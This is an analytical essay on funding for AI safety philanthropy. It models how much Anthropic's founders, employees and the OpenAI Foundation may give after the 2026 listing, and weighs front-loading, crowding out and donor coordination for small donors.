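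Concentration has some advantages. A large funder can employ specialists, and can start an organisation the size of Resolution without spending a year assembling a group of donors. It may also coordinate its grants more easily. But a mistake by its staff affects the whole field, and grantees may hesitate to criticise the funder in public.

### Coefficient Giving's case for more funders

Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, gave four reasons why the field needs other funders in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025).

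Good Ventures declines some excellent opportunities, which other donors can fund. For example, conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy may be a poor fit for Good Ventures.

Policy groups also need donors who add to their credibility, such as right-of-centre donors for a right-of-centre group or European donors for a European one. Many organisations want less than half of their income to come from any one funder, so each dollar from another donor can let Good Ventures give roughly one more without exceeding that limit.

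A third reason is that other funders can correct mistakes. Coefficient Giving acknowledges it was slow to respond when advances in AI made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had already paid for some of this research.

Finally, Coefficient Giving considered the whole field underfunded. Philanthropists gave about $9–15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, roughly 20 times Coefficient Giving's estimate for AI safety in 2024. That ratio implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, which is high compared with Manifund's figure of $566 million for 2025, so Coefficient Giving probably defined AI safety more broadly.

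For these reasons, Coefficient Giving said the grants it could recommend to outside donors were typically 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This claim deserves some caution, because Coefficient Giving made it while recruiting donors and didn't publish the calculation. However, it had little to gain from describing its own marginal grants as comparatively weak, and the first two reasons explain how such a gap could exist between donors with equally good information.

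The growth since then weakens the fourth reason most, unless the number of good projects has grown as fast. More spending by Good Ventures doesn't fill the gaps left by its preferences, and the need for varied funding may even grow, because others must give more to balance a larger grant from the main funder. A new donor in late 2026 therefore has a stronger case for funding what Coefficient Giving won't or shouldn't fund than for adding to its favourite projects. Coefficient Giving's advisory service is for people who give at least $250,000 a year, so a donor with $200,000 would have to find most of these gaps without it.

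### How long fortunes took to become grants

Donors have taken very different lengths of time to move their fortunes into AI safety. Thiel and Musk both profited when eBay bought PayPal in 2002. Thiel made his first matching offer to MIRI three years later, and Musk gave to FLI more than twelve years after the sale. Tallinn began matching donations five years after eBay bought Skype in 2005, and SFF started nine years after that. Moskovitz and Tuna's money first went to AI safety in 2015, three years after Facebook listed its shares, and will not reach $1 billion a year until 2026. Bankman-Fried was the fastest, launching the Future Fund less than three years after FTX started.

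The delay depended on persuasion as well as wealth. Tallinn tested the arguments himself, Musk responded to a letter from AI researchers, and Moskovitz and Tuna relied on an adviser who took about five years to change his mind. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff already worry about AI risk, so persuasion should take less time, which is one reason to expect their money sooner than the older cases suggest. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection that new AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole.

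The list of past funders is a biased guide, though, because it mostly contains people who did give. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found no sign that the money had arrived, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

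## Estimating how much money is still to come

An announcement such as the Navigation Fund's is a poor forecast of future grants on its own. A donor can get a better one by multiplying four numbers:

yearly funding for AI safety = W × h × s × p

- W is the wealth that its owners have promised to charity, at current prices.
- h is the chance that they honour the promise or, for a group of donors, the fraction of the money they will eventually give.
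- s is the share of their giving that goes to AI safety.
- p is the share of the promised capital that they pay out each year.

The result is the amount given per year once giving is under way, so the donor also has to estimate when that will be. Anthropic is the obvious company to try this method on, because its founders and staff have promised more money than anyone else likely to care about AI safety.

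### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge Pollard valued at $112 billion at the listing price. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had valued the same pledge at $37.8 billion, based on the company's $380 billion valuation at the time.

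The $112 billion matches Anthropic's value at its IPO offer price rather than the $1.5 trillion usually given in headlines. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives an offer price of $83 and 13.4 billion shares outstanding, which makes the company worth $1.11 trillion. Forbes estimated that each of the seven founders owned about 1.8% of it, or 12.6% in total, and 80% of that stake is worth $112 billion at the offer price. The $1.5 trillion seems to come from the first trade, at $111.50, which would make the pledge worth about $150 billion.

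Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They touched $73.85 the following week and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026), which summarizes other outlets' reports. The founders' pledge was worth $100 billion at the low and $144 billion at the November close. The $44 billion difference is more than 20 times what the main AI safety funders expect to give in all of 2026.

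If stockholders approve, Anthropic also plans to give 5% of its shares, worth $56 billion at the offer price, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) adds that the board may contribute another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. After one such rise, the fund could own 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so its stake would be worth 2.1 times the original.

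AI safety groups may receive little of this money. Anthropic intends to keep its safety research inside the company, and its example of a use for the fund is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic will keep control of the money. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

Employees' gifts are a third source. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that early hires could have their donations matched three to one, and that Anthropic says about half of its staff take part in donation matching. With a three-to-one match, an early employee who gives $1 million in shares creates $4 million for charity. The company contributes its part in Class N shares, which have no vote but otherwise carry the same rights to the company's profits and assets as ordinary Class A shares,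 according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They generally turn into Class A shares when sold to an outsider, so a charity that wants cash should lose little by receiving them.

How much employees will give is much less certain than the founders' pledge. Ransohoff started from an estimate that employees would put $20–40 billion into donor-advised funds if Anthropic was worth $350 billion. She then assumed $60 billion at a valuation of $900 billion. Scaling the original range in proportion gives $51–103 billion, so her figure is towards the low end of that range.

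### A worked example

Suppose there is an even chance that the founders honour their pledge, that a fifth of the money goes to AI safety, and that they pay out a tenth each year:

$112 billion × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = $1.12 billion a year

That is about 60% of the $1.85 billion that the field's main funders expect to give in 2026. The $112 billion comes from published figures, but the other three inputs are illustrative. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the result.

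| Input | Value in the example | Result with a low value | Result with a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledged wealth | $112 billion | $0.56 billion (at $56 billion) | $2.24 billion (at $224 billion) |
| Chance of honouring the pledge | 50% | $0.45 billion (at 20%) | $2.02 billion (at 90%) |
| Share going to AI safety | 20% | $0.28 billion (at 5%) | $2.80 billion (at 50%) |
| Share paid out each year | 10% | $0.11 billion (at 1%) | $2.24 billion (at 20%) |

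The payout rate changes the estimate most, since a founder who gives 1% a year and one who gives 20% could both claim to be keeping the same pledge. Annual funding for AI safety ranges from less than $6 million, with every input at its low value, to $20 billion, with every input at its high value.

Neither extreme is likely, because all the inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. Treating the low and high values of each input as the ends of an 80% confidence interval, with log-normal distributions and inputs that vary independently, gives a more useful range. The median is then about $340 million a year, with an 80% range from $40 million to $2.9 billion. A few very high outcomes raise the average to about $1.4 billion, but the yearly total exceeds $1.1 billion in only about a quarter of cases. So a charity that budgeted around the worked example would probably receive less than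 it expected.

The inputs may not be independent, though. Founders who worry more about AI may give a larger share to AI safety and give it sooner. Suppose half the money belongs to people who give 35% to AI safety and pay out 15% a year, and the other half to people who give 5% and pay out 5%. The averages are still 20% and 10%, but the result rises from $1.12 billion to $1.54 billion.

### Whether the founders will keep the pledge

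Transformer points out that nobody can force the donors to follow through. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, told the magazine that some of the movement's leading figures had already changed their values. In a comment on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025), Nick Laing expected "moderate-heavy disappointment". He argued that most people become more selfish as they get rich, and that very few people under 40 have given away millions after a windfall.

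Others expect Anthropic's staff mostly to honour their pledges. They include Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has harshly criticised effective altruism, and David Callahan, the editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, who asked what else anyone would do with so much money. A founder who gave away 80% of a $20 billion stake would still have $4 billion, so honouring the pledge wouldn't require much personal sacrifice.

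Some evidence also dates from before the founders were rich. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about his own donations on GiveWell's blog in 2010. He and his fellow founder Jack Clark have signed Giving What We Can's pledge to donate at least 10% of their income. Laing's general rule is therefore a weaker guide to Amodei than to an engineer who joined in 2025 and first thought about charity when the company offered to match gifts. A 50% chance looks too low for Amodei, though it may be reasonable for the seven founders together if partial or very late giving counts as a failure.

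For employees, h depends on how much they have already handed over. It is close to 1 for shares already in a donor-advised fund. But many employees can't yet give away most of their shares, so much of what they intend to give still depends on what they decide in 2027.

### How quickly they will give

Callahan was optimistic about what the donors will "eventually" do, but he also said that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all early on, partly because they're busy. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. If the founders gave only 1.25% a year, the middle of Reich's range for rich people in general, their pledge would produce $140 million a year for AI safety instead of $1.12 billion.

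Soskis nevertheless expects AI donors to act with more urgency, because they see both extreme danger and great promise in the technology. Adam Nash says people working in AI are already giving, but he has a commercial interest in that being true, since he runs Daffy, a company that provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff. Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg provide better evidence. They started their philanthropies around the time Facebook listed its shares, while most earlier technology billionaires waited until long after their companies had gone public.

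Short AI timelines may not make people give faster. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 has a reason to fund safety work in 2027, but may also expect Anthropic's shares to rise several times over by then, which is a reason to wait. In March, would-be buyers were reportedly struggling to find employees willing to sell. Some of Anthropic's donors may also agree with MacAskill and Davidson that philanthropists should save most of their money for the intelligence explosion, so they could sincerely intend to give and still pay out only 2% a year.

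Even donors who want to give quickly have to find something to fund. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that philanthropic money is hard to spend and that having it doesn't automatically lead to spending it. The shortage of AI safety grantmakers makes this harder. For these reasons, 10% is better treated as an optimistic figure for the first few years than as a cautious one.

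### How much will go to AI safety

Anthropic's donors have many other interests. Transformer expected much of the money to go to global health charities, especially if donors leave the choice to GiveWell or Coefficient Giving. Animal welfare groups also hope for a share. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says at least one founder will soon give to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Kaplan, another founder, recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. Many people answer that question with malaria or poverty.

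On the other hand, Anthropic's staff know more about AI safety than about almost any other cause. Karnofsky, who now works there, has written that many of them are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to groups that review AI companies' safety claims. As a rough comparison, Coefficient Giving's grants this year made it seem plausible that about half of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth is for AI safety. If so, 20% may be too low for founders who have spent their careers on AI.

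The estimate also depends on which kinds of giving it includes. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and its employees had given $401,250 to four such candidates by March. Donors should count this money if they care about elections, but not if they fund technical research.

Many decisions depend on the share going to one kind of AI safety work. In the discussion of Kaufman's post, David Manheim suggested that Anthropic money would probably do little for campaigns to pause AI development but could bring an influx of funding to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Some groups also refuse money from people at AI companies because of conflicts of interest. If 20% of the founders' giving went to AI safety but none of it went to groups that want a pause, a donor to those groups should set s at zero and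 expect no new competition from the founders.

### What a fall in share prices would do

Anthropic's market price is based on trading in a small part of the company, since the offering covered only about 8.4% of the shares. Insiders will be able to sell many more over the coming year, and MarketWatch warned that this extra supply could push the price down. In a recent example, shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after it listed, hurting employees who had kept theirs, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

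*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The company had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Its cash makes a sudden collapse unlikely, but it needs revenue to keep growing fast to pay for those commitments. Disappointing growth could cut the share price long before it threatened the company's survival.

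A crash would still leave a lot of money. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on Kaufman's post who was about 95% sure that AI was in a bubble, pointed out that the founders would have billions even if Anthropic's value dropped to $100 billion. Their pledge would then be worth about $10 billion, and with the other inputs of the worked example unchanged, the estimate would be $100 million a year. That would be a serious shortfall for anyone who had planned on $1.1 billion, but it is more than any AI safety funder except Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

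The comparison with FTX is also weaker than it looks. Kaufman told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares. A charity that had already sold its Anthropic shares should be safe, but one that had only been promised shares would lose out, much as FTX's grantees did when their unpaid grants vanished.

### When the money can arrive

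A lock-up is a period after a stock market listing in which insiders may not sell their shares. Anthropic's agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, counting those that people could still obtain through stock options and similar rights. The company will release them in stages, which MarketWatch took from the prospectus:

| Date | Shares released |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million |
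| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Two trading days after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| Over the following year | The rest, in stages after each earnings report |

The first release was for current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. The released shares were worth $26 billion at the offer price, so some staff could already have made large gifts in 2026. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Only about a tenth of the locked-up shares will be free by 2 February.

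Even after employees can sell their shares, a donation can take a year or more to pay for any work. An employee may give shares to a donor-advised fund in April 2027, choose an adviser that summer, recommend a first grant in December, and see the recipient hire people in 2028.

If the founders give a quarter of the example's yearly amount in 2027, half in 2028 and the full amount from 2029, AI safety would get $280 million in 2027, $560 million in 2028 and $1.12 billion a year from 2029. This schedule may be optimistic, because earlier donors usually took at least three years after making their fortunes to start funding AI safety. On the shortest AI timelines, in which AI can replace the best human researchers during 2027, most of the founders' money would come too late to help prepare for that event.

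### The OpenAI Foundation and Ransohoff's estimate

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company. Ransohoff valued the stake at about $220 billion in May 2026, using a company value of $850 billion. Olson put it at $130 billion in October, which implies a company value of $500 billion. The lower figure is probably out of date, because otherwise OpenAI would have lost 40% of its value between May and October.

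How much the foundation gives to AI safety depends mainly on how fast it pays out and what it funds. The risk of a broken pledge hardly matters, since a nonprofit already owns the shares. Manifund expected the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, or 0.11% of its $220 billion. If it paid out 5% a year, AI safety would get $550 million at 5% of grants, or $2.2 billion at 20%. The foundation could therefore overtake Coefficient Giving even if OpenAI's value didn't rise, but it would first need to raise money, for example by selling shares, and hire more grantmakers.

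Ransohoff's estimate covers all causes. She added three pools of money:

- $220 billion from the OpenAI Foundation
- $90 billion from Anthropic's founders, assuming a company value of $900 billion, a combined stake of 13% and the 80% pledge
- $60 billion from Anthropic's employees

She assumed that the owners of this $370 billion would want to spend 10% of it a year, or $37 billion. If company values doubled and the owners wanted to spend 15%, the annual total would approach $100 billion. For comparison, Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity.

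Ransohoff called her sums napkin math and described the result as intended spending. She acknowledged that the real amount could be lower if the companies did badly or the donors were more cautious. News reports have nonetheless presented her estimate as a forecast of "at least" $37 billion.

Her 10% payout rate is less conservative than she thought. She defended it by noting that foundations pay out 5–9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%, but foundations or similar bodies would probably hold most of the $370 billion. Applying 7% to the money from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, and 22.5% to the employees' money, gives $35 billion, slightly less than her total. At Reich's rate of 1–1.5%, the payout would be only about $4–6 billion.

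The procedure turns these pools into a forecast of AI safety funding using the inputs below, which are again illustrative. They include a higher payout rate for employees than for founders, because donor-advised funds pay out faster, and a very low AI safety share for the Public Benefit Fund, because Anthropic has described other uses for it.

| Source | Wealth | Honoured | To AI safety | Paid each year | Yearly result |
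|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | 50% | 20% | 10% | $1.12 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | $60 billion | 50% | 20% | 20% | $1.20 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | $56 billion | 90% | 2% | 5% | $0.05 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | 100% | 5% | 5% | $0.55 billion |

The total is $2.9 billion a year. About $250 million of that is already counted in the OpenAI Foundation's 2026 figures, so roughly $2.7 billion is new. If existing funders kept giving at the 2026 rate, AI safety funding would rise from $1.85 billion to about $4.5 billion a year. The employees contribute more than the founders in this example, though they promised about half as much, which is a reason to pay as much attention to the lock-up and the donor-advised funds as to the founders' public pledge.

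### How earlier forecasts have done

Kaufman started a debate about Anthropic money on 4 December 2025. He usually gave away half his income, but was considering giving more from his savings because he expected Anthropic's staff to bring billions of dollars to the causes he supported. At the time, a market on the forecasting site Manifold had a median date of June 2027 for Anthropic's stock market listing.

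Anthropic listed about seven months before that median. A median leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date, so the early listing doesn't make the market wrong, but anyone who planned around June 2027 had less time than expected.

Dickens was much more sceptical. Replying to Kaufman, he put the chance of a listing by the end of 2028 at 30%, of a later listing at 20%, and of no listing at all at 50%. The 50% included the possibilities that Anthropic would fail as a business, that it would build AGI first, and that everyone would be dead. A common scoring method squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores zero and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Dickens's 30% scores 0.49, which is poor. But he called it an off-the-cuff guess, and one result is weak evidence of anyone's general skill at forecasting.

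He argued that people usually finish things later than they plan, but that didn't hold in this case. He also argued that young, fast-growing, unprofitable companies often fail, and that effective altruists had relied too much on money from FTX before it collapsed. Anthropic's positive cash flow in 2026 weakens the comparison, but his warning about relying on one company's money still applies, because a listing doesn't turn promised shares into grants.

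Another commenter, Josh You, noted that staff could sell shares before any listing if Anthropic arranged it. The company did so in February 2026, letting current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth.

Kaufman's main claim was that a dollar would do more good in late 2025 than a year or so later. As an illustration, he imagined other donors giving his favourite charity $1 million one year and $10 million the next. Total AI safety grants have risen about two and a half to three times, so he was right about the direction. But nearly half of the increase in Manifund's figures came from Coefficient Giving, and about a fifth from the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's staff had little chance to contribute before the listing, so people who gave early because they expected money from Anthropic's staff made a good decision partly for the wrong reason.

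Vasco Grilo had doubted that a donated dollar would do much less good in 2026 than in 2025. He reasoned that large funders could also foresee the new money, and would already have moved some spending forward until a dollar did about as much good in either year. The jump in Coefficient Giving's grants suggests that it moved too little of its spending into 2025. But the last dollar may not have done less good in 2026, because the number of projects worth funding also grew.

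It is too early to judge Laing's prediction that the donors themselves would disappoint. The founders' pledge has tripled in value since March and about half of Anthropic's staff take part in matching, but the owners still hold most of the shares. The coming year will provide the first real evidence, though outsiders may see only part of it. US donor-advised funds don't have to publish which donor recommended a grant, so the accounts of AI safety groups may show that money has arrived but not whose it was.

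## Adjusting a gift for what other donors will do

Small donors can't control how much richer people will give, but they can give earlier and avoid paying for work that someone else would have funded. The usual advice to anyone who expects a wave of new money is to front-load their giving. How good that advice is depends on whether other donors would change their own plans in response.

### Kaufman's example

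In December 2025, Kaufman imagined a supporter with $200,000 to give to a charity that would get $1 million from other donors that year and $10 million the next. If the supporter gives it all in the first year, the charity has $1.2 million that year and $10 million the next. If the supporter splits the money evenly between the two years, the charity has $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The plans differ only in when the charity gets the second $100,000, which would raise the first year's funding by 9% or the second year's by 1%.

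When a commenter asked about diminishing returns, Kaufman replied that his argument was more about smooth funding, which he thinks projects can use much more productively. If the charity gets the whole gift up front, it has to grow 8.3-fold in a year instead of 9.2-fold. Neither is smooth, but the larger early budget might pay for a manager to hire the rest of the staff.

Kaufman didn't put a number on the benefit. If the good a charity does each year rises with the logarithm of its budget, giving everything now adds 0.182, splitting the money between this year and next adds 0.105, and giving everything next year adds 0.020. On that assumption, giving now is 1.7 times as good as splitting and about nine times as good as waiting.

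### How fast saved money must grow

These figures assume that the $200,000 earns nothing while the supporter waits. With logarithmic returns, the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1 divided by the year's budget. If the supporter gives everything now, the last dollar goes to a charity with $1.2 million, and a dollar next year would go to one with $10 million. The early dollar does 10 ÷ 1.2 = 8.3 times as much good, so keeping even one dollar back pays only if it grows more than 8.3-fold in a year. In general:

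break-even growth = others' later funding ÷ (others' funding now + the gift)

If other donors' funding only triples, from $1 million to $3 million, the break-even falls to 2.5. That is still far more than most investments return in a year.

The answer also depends on how quickly returns diminish. The table gives the break-even for the same $200,000 gift under three assumptions, including the exponent of 0.3 that Cook and Corlouer used for research spending.

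| Others' funding next year (now $1 million) | Logarithmic returns | Exponent of 0.3 | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 8.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| $3 million | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| $1 million | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

In the bottom row, other funding stays flat and the break-even is below 1. The supporter should then hold some money back even if it earns nothing, because splitting the gift evenly avoids giving the charity a lot one year and little the next.

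Two adjustments to the break-even matter in practice. A 20% chance that saved money becomes useless raises it by a quarter, from 2.5 to 3.1. New projects lower it, because later funding is spread across more of them. If funding triples while the number of equally good projects doubles, funding per project rises by only half, and a small donor's break-even is about 1.5.

For a donor choosing in December 2026, a tenfold jump in funding across the whole field is too much to expect. A small gift barely changes the field's total, so the return that saved money needs to break even is roughly the growth rate of everyone else's funding. If AI safety funding rises from $1.85 billion to about $4.5 billion a year by 2029, as in the illustrative forecast, saved money must grow by 34% a year. If the only new money is $340 million a year, the median estimate for Anthropic's founders, it must grow by 6%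 a year, which an ordinary share portfolio might return.

So the field-wide case for front-loading depends on how reliable the forecast of new money is. For a single charity, the case can be much stronger or weaker. The income of a five-person group whose work appeals to Anthropic's staff could rise tenfold while the field's income grows by a fifth. A group that refuses money from AI companies' employees may get no increase, so the forecast gives its supporters little reason to hurry.

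### What Kaufman did with his own money

Kaufman followed his own advice. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026) reports that he and his wife, Julia, had given half their income since 2014. In 2025 they drew on savings to give 81%, about $143,000. They plan to keep drawing down their savings outside retirement accounts, and he thinks they should also stop contributing to those accounts.

By then other donors had become his secondary reason. His main reason was that transformative AI is coming very quickly and now is a key time to influence how it goes. He argued that savings would improve his family's lives only if AI turns out not to matter much, which he considers increasingly unlikely. If things go very badly, savings are mostly useless, and if they go very well, the family doesn't need the money.

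Few people could copy this safely. The couple's net worth rose 18% after inflation in the same year because of the shares in their retirement accounts. They would have about $1 million left after paying off their house, part of which they rent out. Someone without that cushion would face a much larger personal risk if AI progress stalled.

### Whether large funders cancel the advantage

If Vasco Grilo was right that large funders anticipate new money and spend sooner because of it, small donors gain little by giving sooner themselves. He also questioned how much giving would grow. Donors connected to effective altruism were giving about $900 million a year, so tenfold growth would have meant $9 billion in 2026, equal to 3% of Anthropic's $300 billion valuation at the time.

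In Kaufman's example, suppose a large funder will provide half of next year's $10 million. If it moves $4.5 million of that forward, the charity has $5.5 million in each year, and the small supporter gains nothing by giving early. If it moves only $1 million, the charity has $2 million and then $9 million, and the break-even for the $200,000 gift is 4.1, which is half the original figure but still high. So the objection is decisive only if large funders move nearly all the money they should.

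Coefficient Giving's recent behaviour is the best available test. In December 2025, the month Kaufman wrote, it already expected to give much more in 2026, but it set aside only $175 million for GiveWell's global health recommendations. It raised that to $1 billion in July. On 30 November it added $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028 (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

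Reid's explanation, which is close to Grilo's theory, is that Coefficient Giving wants to spend flexible money now, before more funders support the same programmes and saving a life costs more. But Reid attributes the speed-up mainly to Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to give faster, so the expected new donors are at most part of the reason for it.

The theory is less accurate about timing. A small donor could see the Anthropic money coming in December 2025, but the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, took another seven months to make its large increase. Even then, it funded grants more slowly than it committed money. Reid reports that by the end of November 2026 it had funded 30 grants that year on GiveWell's recommendation, worth $373 million, a little over a third of the $1 billion committed for the year. Its published plans were also a poor guide to its later ones. In July it called the $1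 billion a one-off surge, but four months later it promised $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and another $2 billion for malaria over two years.

All of this concerns global health, where GiveWell has spent nearly two decades finding programmes that can absorb money. The evidence for AI safety is less direct. Coefficient Giving has made more catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026 than in all previous years combined. But it attributes the increase partly to AI progress, which would be a reason to spend more even if no new donors were coming.

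Coefficient Giving could only partly even out AI safety spending over time, even if it tried. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it had "basically no idea" how much money would come, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. Grantmakers are also scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that one new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, so a few unfilled jobs can hold back over $100 million. Coefficient Giving wrote in March that it was preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028, which suggests that it had not finished shifting spending to earlier years.

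Large funders have probably removed some of the advantage of giving early, but not most of it. A donor who expects a charity's funding to triple could reasonably use a break-even somewhat below 2.5. A donor should assume that timing makes no difference only if they think Coefficient Giving has already funded the charity as fully as it ever will.

### Crowding out, step by step

A large funder can also respond to the gift itself. Suppose a research group needs $200,000 to build a test for deception in AI models:

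1. A small donor pays for the test.
2. A large funder that would have paid sees that the group no longer needs the money, and gives it nothing.
3. The group builds the same test it would have built anyway.
4. The large funder has $200,000 more than it would have had.

The small donor's gift in effect paid for whatever the large funder does with the $200,000 it would otherwise have spent on the test.

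*How to think about displacing Good Ventures in funding GiveWell Labs?* (2013) discusses an early case, when Good Ventures was investing most of its money until it knew more. A donor who covered costs that Good Ventures would otherwise have covered was in effect letting it invest more for later giving. The post compares this with putting the same money in a donor-advised fund. Good Ventures could invest at lower cost because of its scale, but a donor who expected to disagree with its later choices would do better to keep control of the money by using the fund. Good Ventures is now spending faster, so the money it saves should reach another project sooner, unless no grantmaker has time to find one.

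How much this matters depends on how likely the large funder is to pay for the test later if the small donor doesn't. Suppose the test does 20 units of good a year until AGI arrives in five years, or 100 units in total. If the large funder pays a year later instead, the test does only 80. The large funder's weakest grants do 30 units of good per $200,000. The table shows where the expected value of the small donor's gift comes from.

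| Chance of later rescue | A test nobody else would have funded | An earlier start | Money the large funder saves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 15 | 75 |
| 90% | 10 | 18 | 27 | 55 |

Even with a 90% chance that a large funder would rescue the test, the gift keeps more than half its value. If the donor's best alternative does 60 units of good and no large funder would ever fund it, the test is still the better choice until the chance of rescue passes 80%. If the large funder leaves the saved money idle until it is too late to help, the gift's value falls to 60 units at a 50% chance of rescue and 28 units at 90%.

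Short AI timelines make the earlier start more valuable. If AGI is two years away and the test would still do 100 units of good in that time, a year's delay loses 50 units instead of 20, and the totals become 90 and 82. A donor who expects AGI soon should therefore worry less about crowding out other donors and more about delay.

An organisation that needs money every year is a different case, because an early gift may not save the large funder anything. The gift pays for an extra year of work, and the large funder then starts paying when it would have started anyway. Kaufman, for example, wishes he had given much more to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, before Open Philanthropy began to fund it. The organisation still got its large funder, but he missed the chance to help it grow sooner.

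A gift's value also depends heavily on when it crowds out other donations. The charity in the earlier example has $1 million this year and $10 million next year. If a $200,000 gift leads other donors to give $200,000 less this year, the charity gains nothing. If they give $200,000 less next year instead, the charity has $1.2 million and then $9.8 million, and with logarithmic returns the gift keeps 89% of its value to the charity. The other donors also have $200,000 to spend elsewhere. Front-loading therefore keeps most of its value when the crowding out happens next year, because the charity gets the extra money when it has little and loses the same amount after its budget has grown.

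### The giver's dilemma

Donors who understand crowding out have a reason to hide their plans and wait for others to give. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob is going to give, she can leave the gap to him and support something else, and he can do the same to her. GiveWell's preferred solution was for both to be honest and each pay half.

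That year GiveWell faced the problem with a real donor, who had disclosed a plan to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI could use at most $6.3 million well, while the donor put the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell counted the gift towards its own target, it would recommend that other donors give $1 million less, and SCI would end up with $6.3 million whether or not the donor gave. If the donor had kept the plan private until the end of the season, SCI would have raised $7.3 million.

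GiveWell set the target halfway between the two, at $6.8 million. It acknowledged that it was improvising, but the donor agreed that the target was fair. The $1 million gift therefore raised SCI's total by $500,000. A commenter, David Barry, preferred to weight each side's target by the money behind it, in which case the gift would have added only about $220,000.

Another commenter, Michelle Hutchinson, questioned the ideal of splitting. If Alice and Bob have similar values, she argued, they should share what they know, let one of them fill the gap, and give the other's money to the next-best charity they can find together. It then hardly matters whose money goes where. Crowding out is a serious loss only when the donor thinks the large funder will spend the saved money badly or too late. A donor who trusts Coefficient Giving's judgement on AI safety can be fully open with its staff. Someone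 who gives because they disagree with its judgement has more reason to choose projects it has already rejected.

### Remedies that funders have tried

GiveWell's simplest remedy was to have Good Ventures announce its grants before the giving season began, using only rough projections of what individuals would give. If Good Ventures had waited until the end of the season, it could have brought every charity to its exact target, and other people's choices between those charities would have had no effect. GiveWell also avoided frequent updates on each charity's progress, and planned to give notice only when a charity seemed sure to raise as much as it could use well.

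Donors to AI safety rarely get much warning of what other donors will give. Coefficient Giving has published its malaria commitments up to 2028, but nothing comparable for individual AI safety groups. A donor with $200,000 can get some of this information by asking a group which funders it has applied to, when they will decide, and what it will do if they refuse.

Another remedy is for a large funder to commit to paying a fixed percentage of a funding gap, so that a small donor's dollar seems to add a full dollar. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that this can fail when the unfilled part of a gap carries over to the next year ("funging" is slang for crowding out). Suppose a charity has a $1 million gap and the large funder pays half of whatever remains each year. A small donor's $100,000 has its full effect in the first year. But the remaining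 gap is then $400,000 instead of $500,000, so the large funder pays $50,000 less in the second year and $25,000 less in the third. If nothing else changes, it eventually saves the whole $100,000. The charity still gets the money sooner, which is worth most when AGI may be near.

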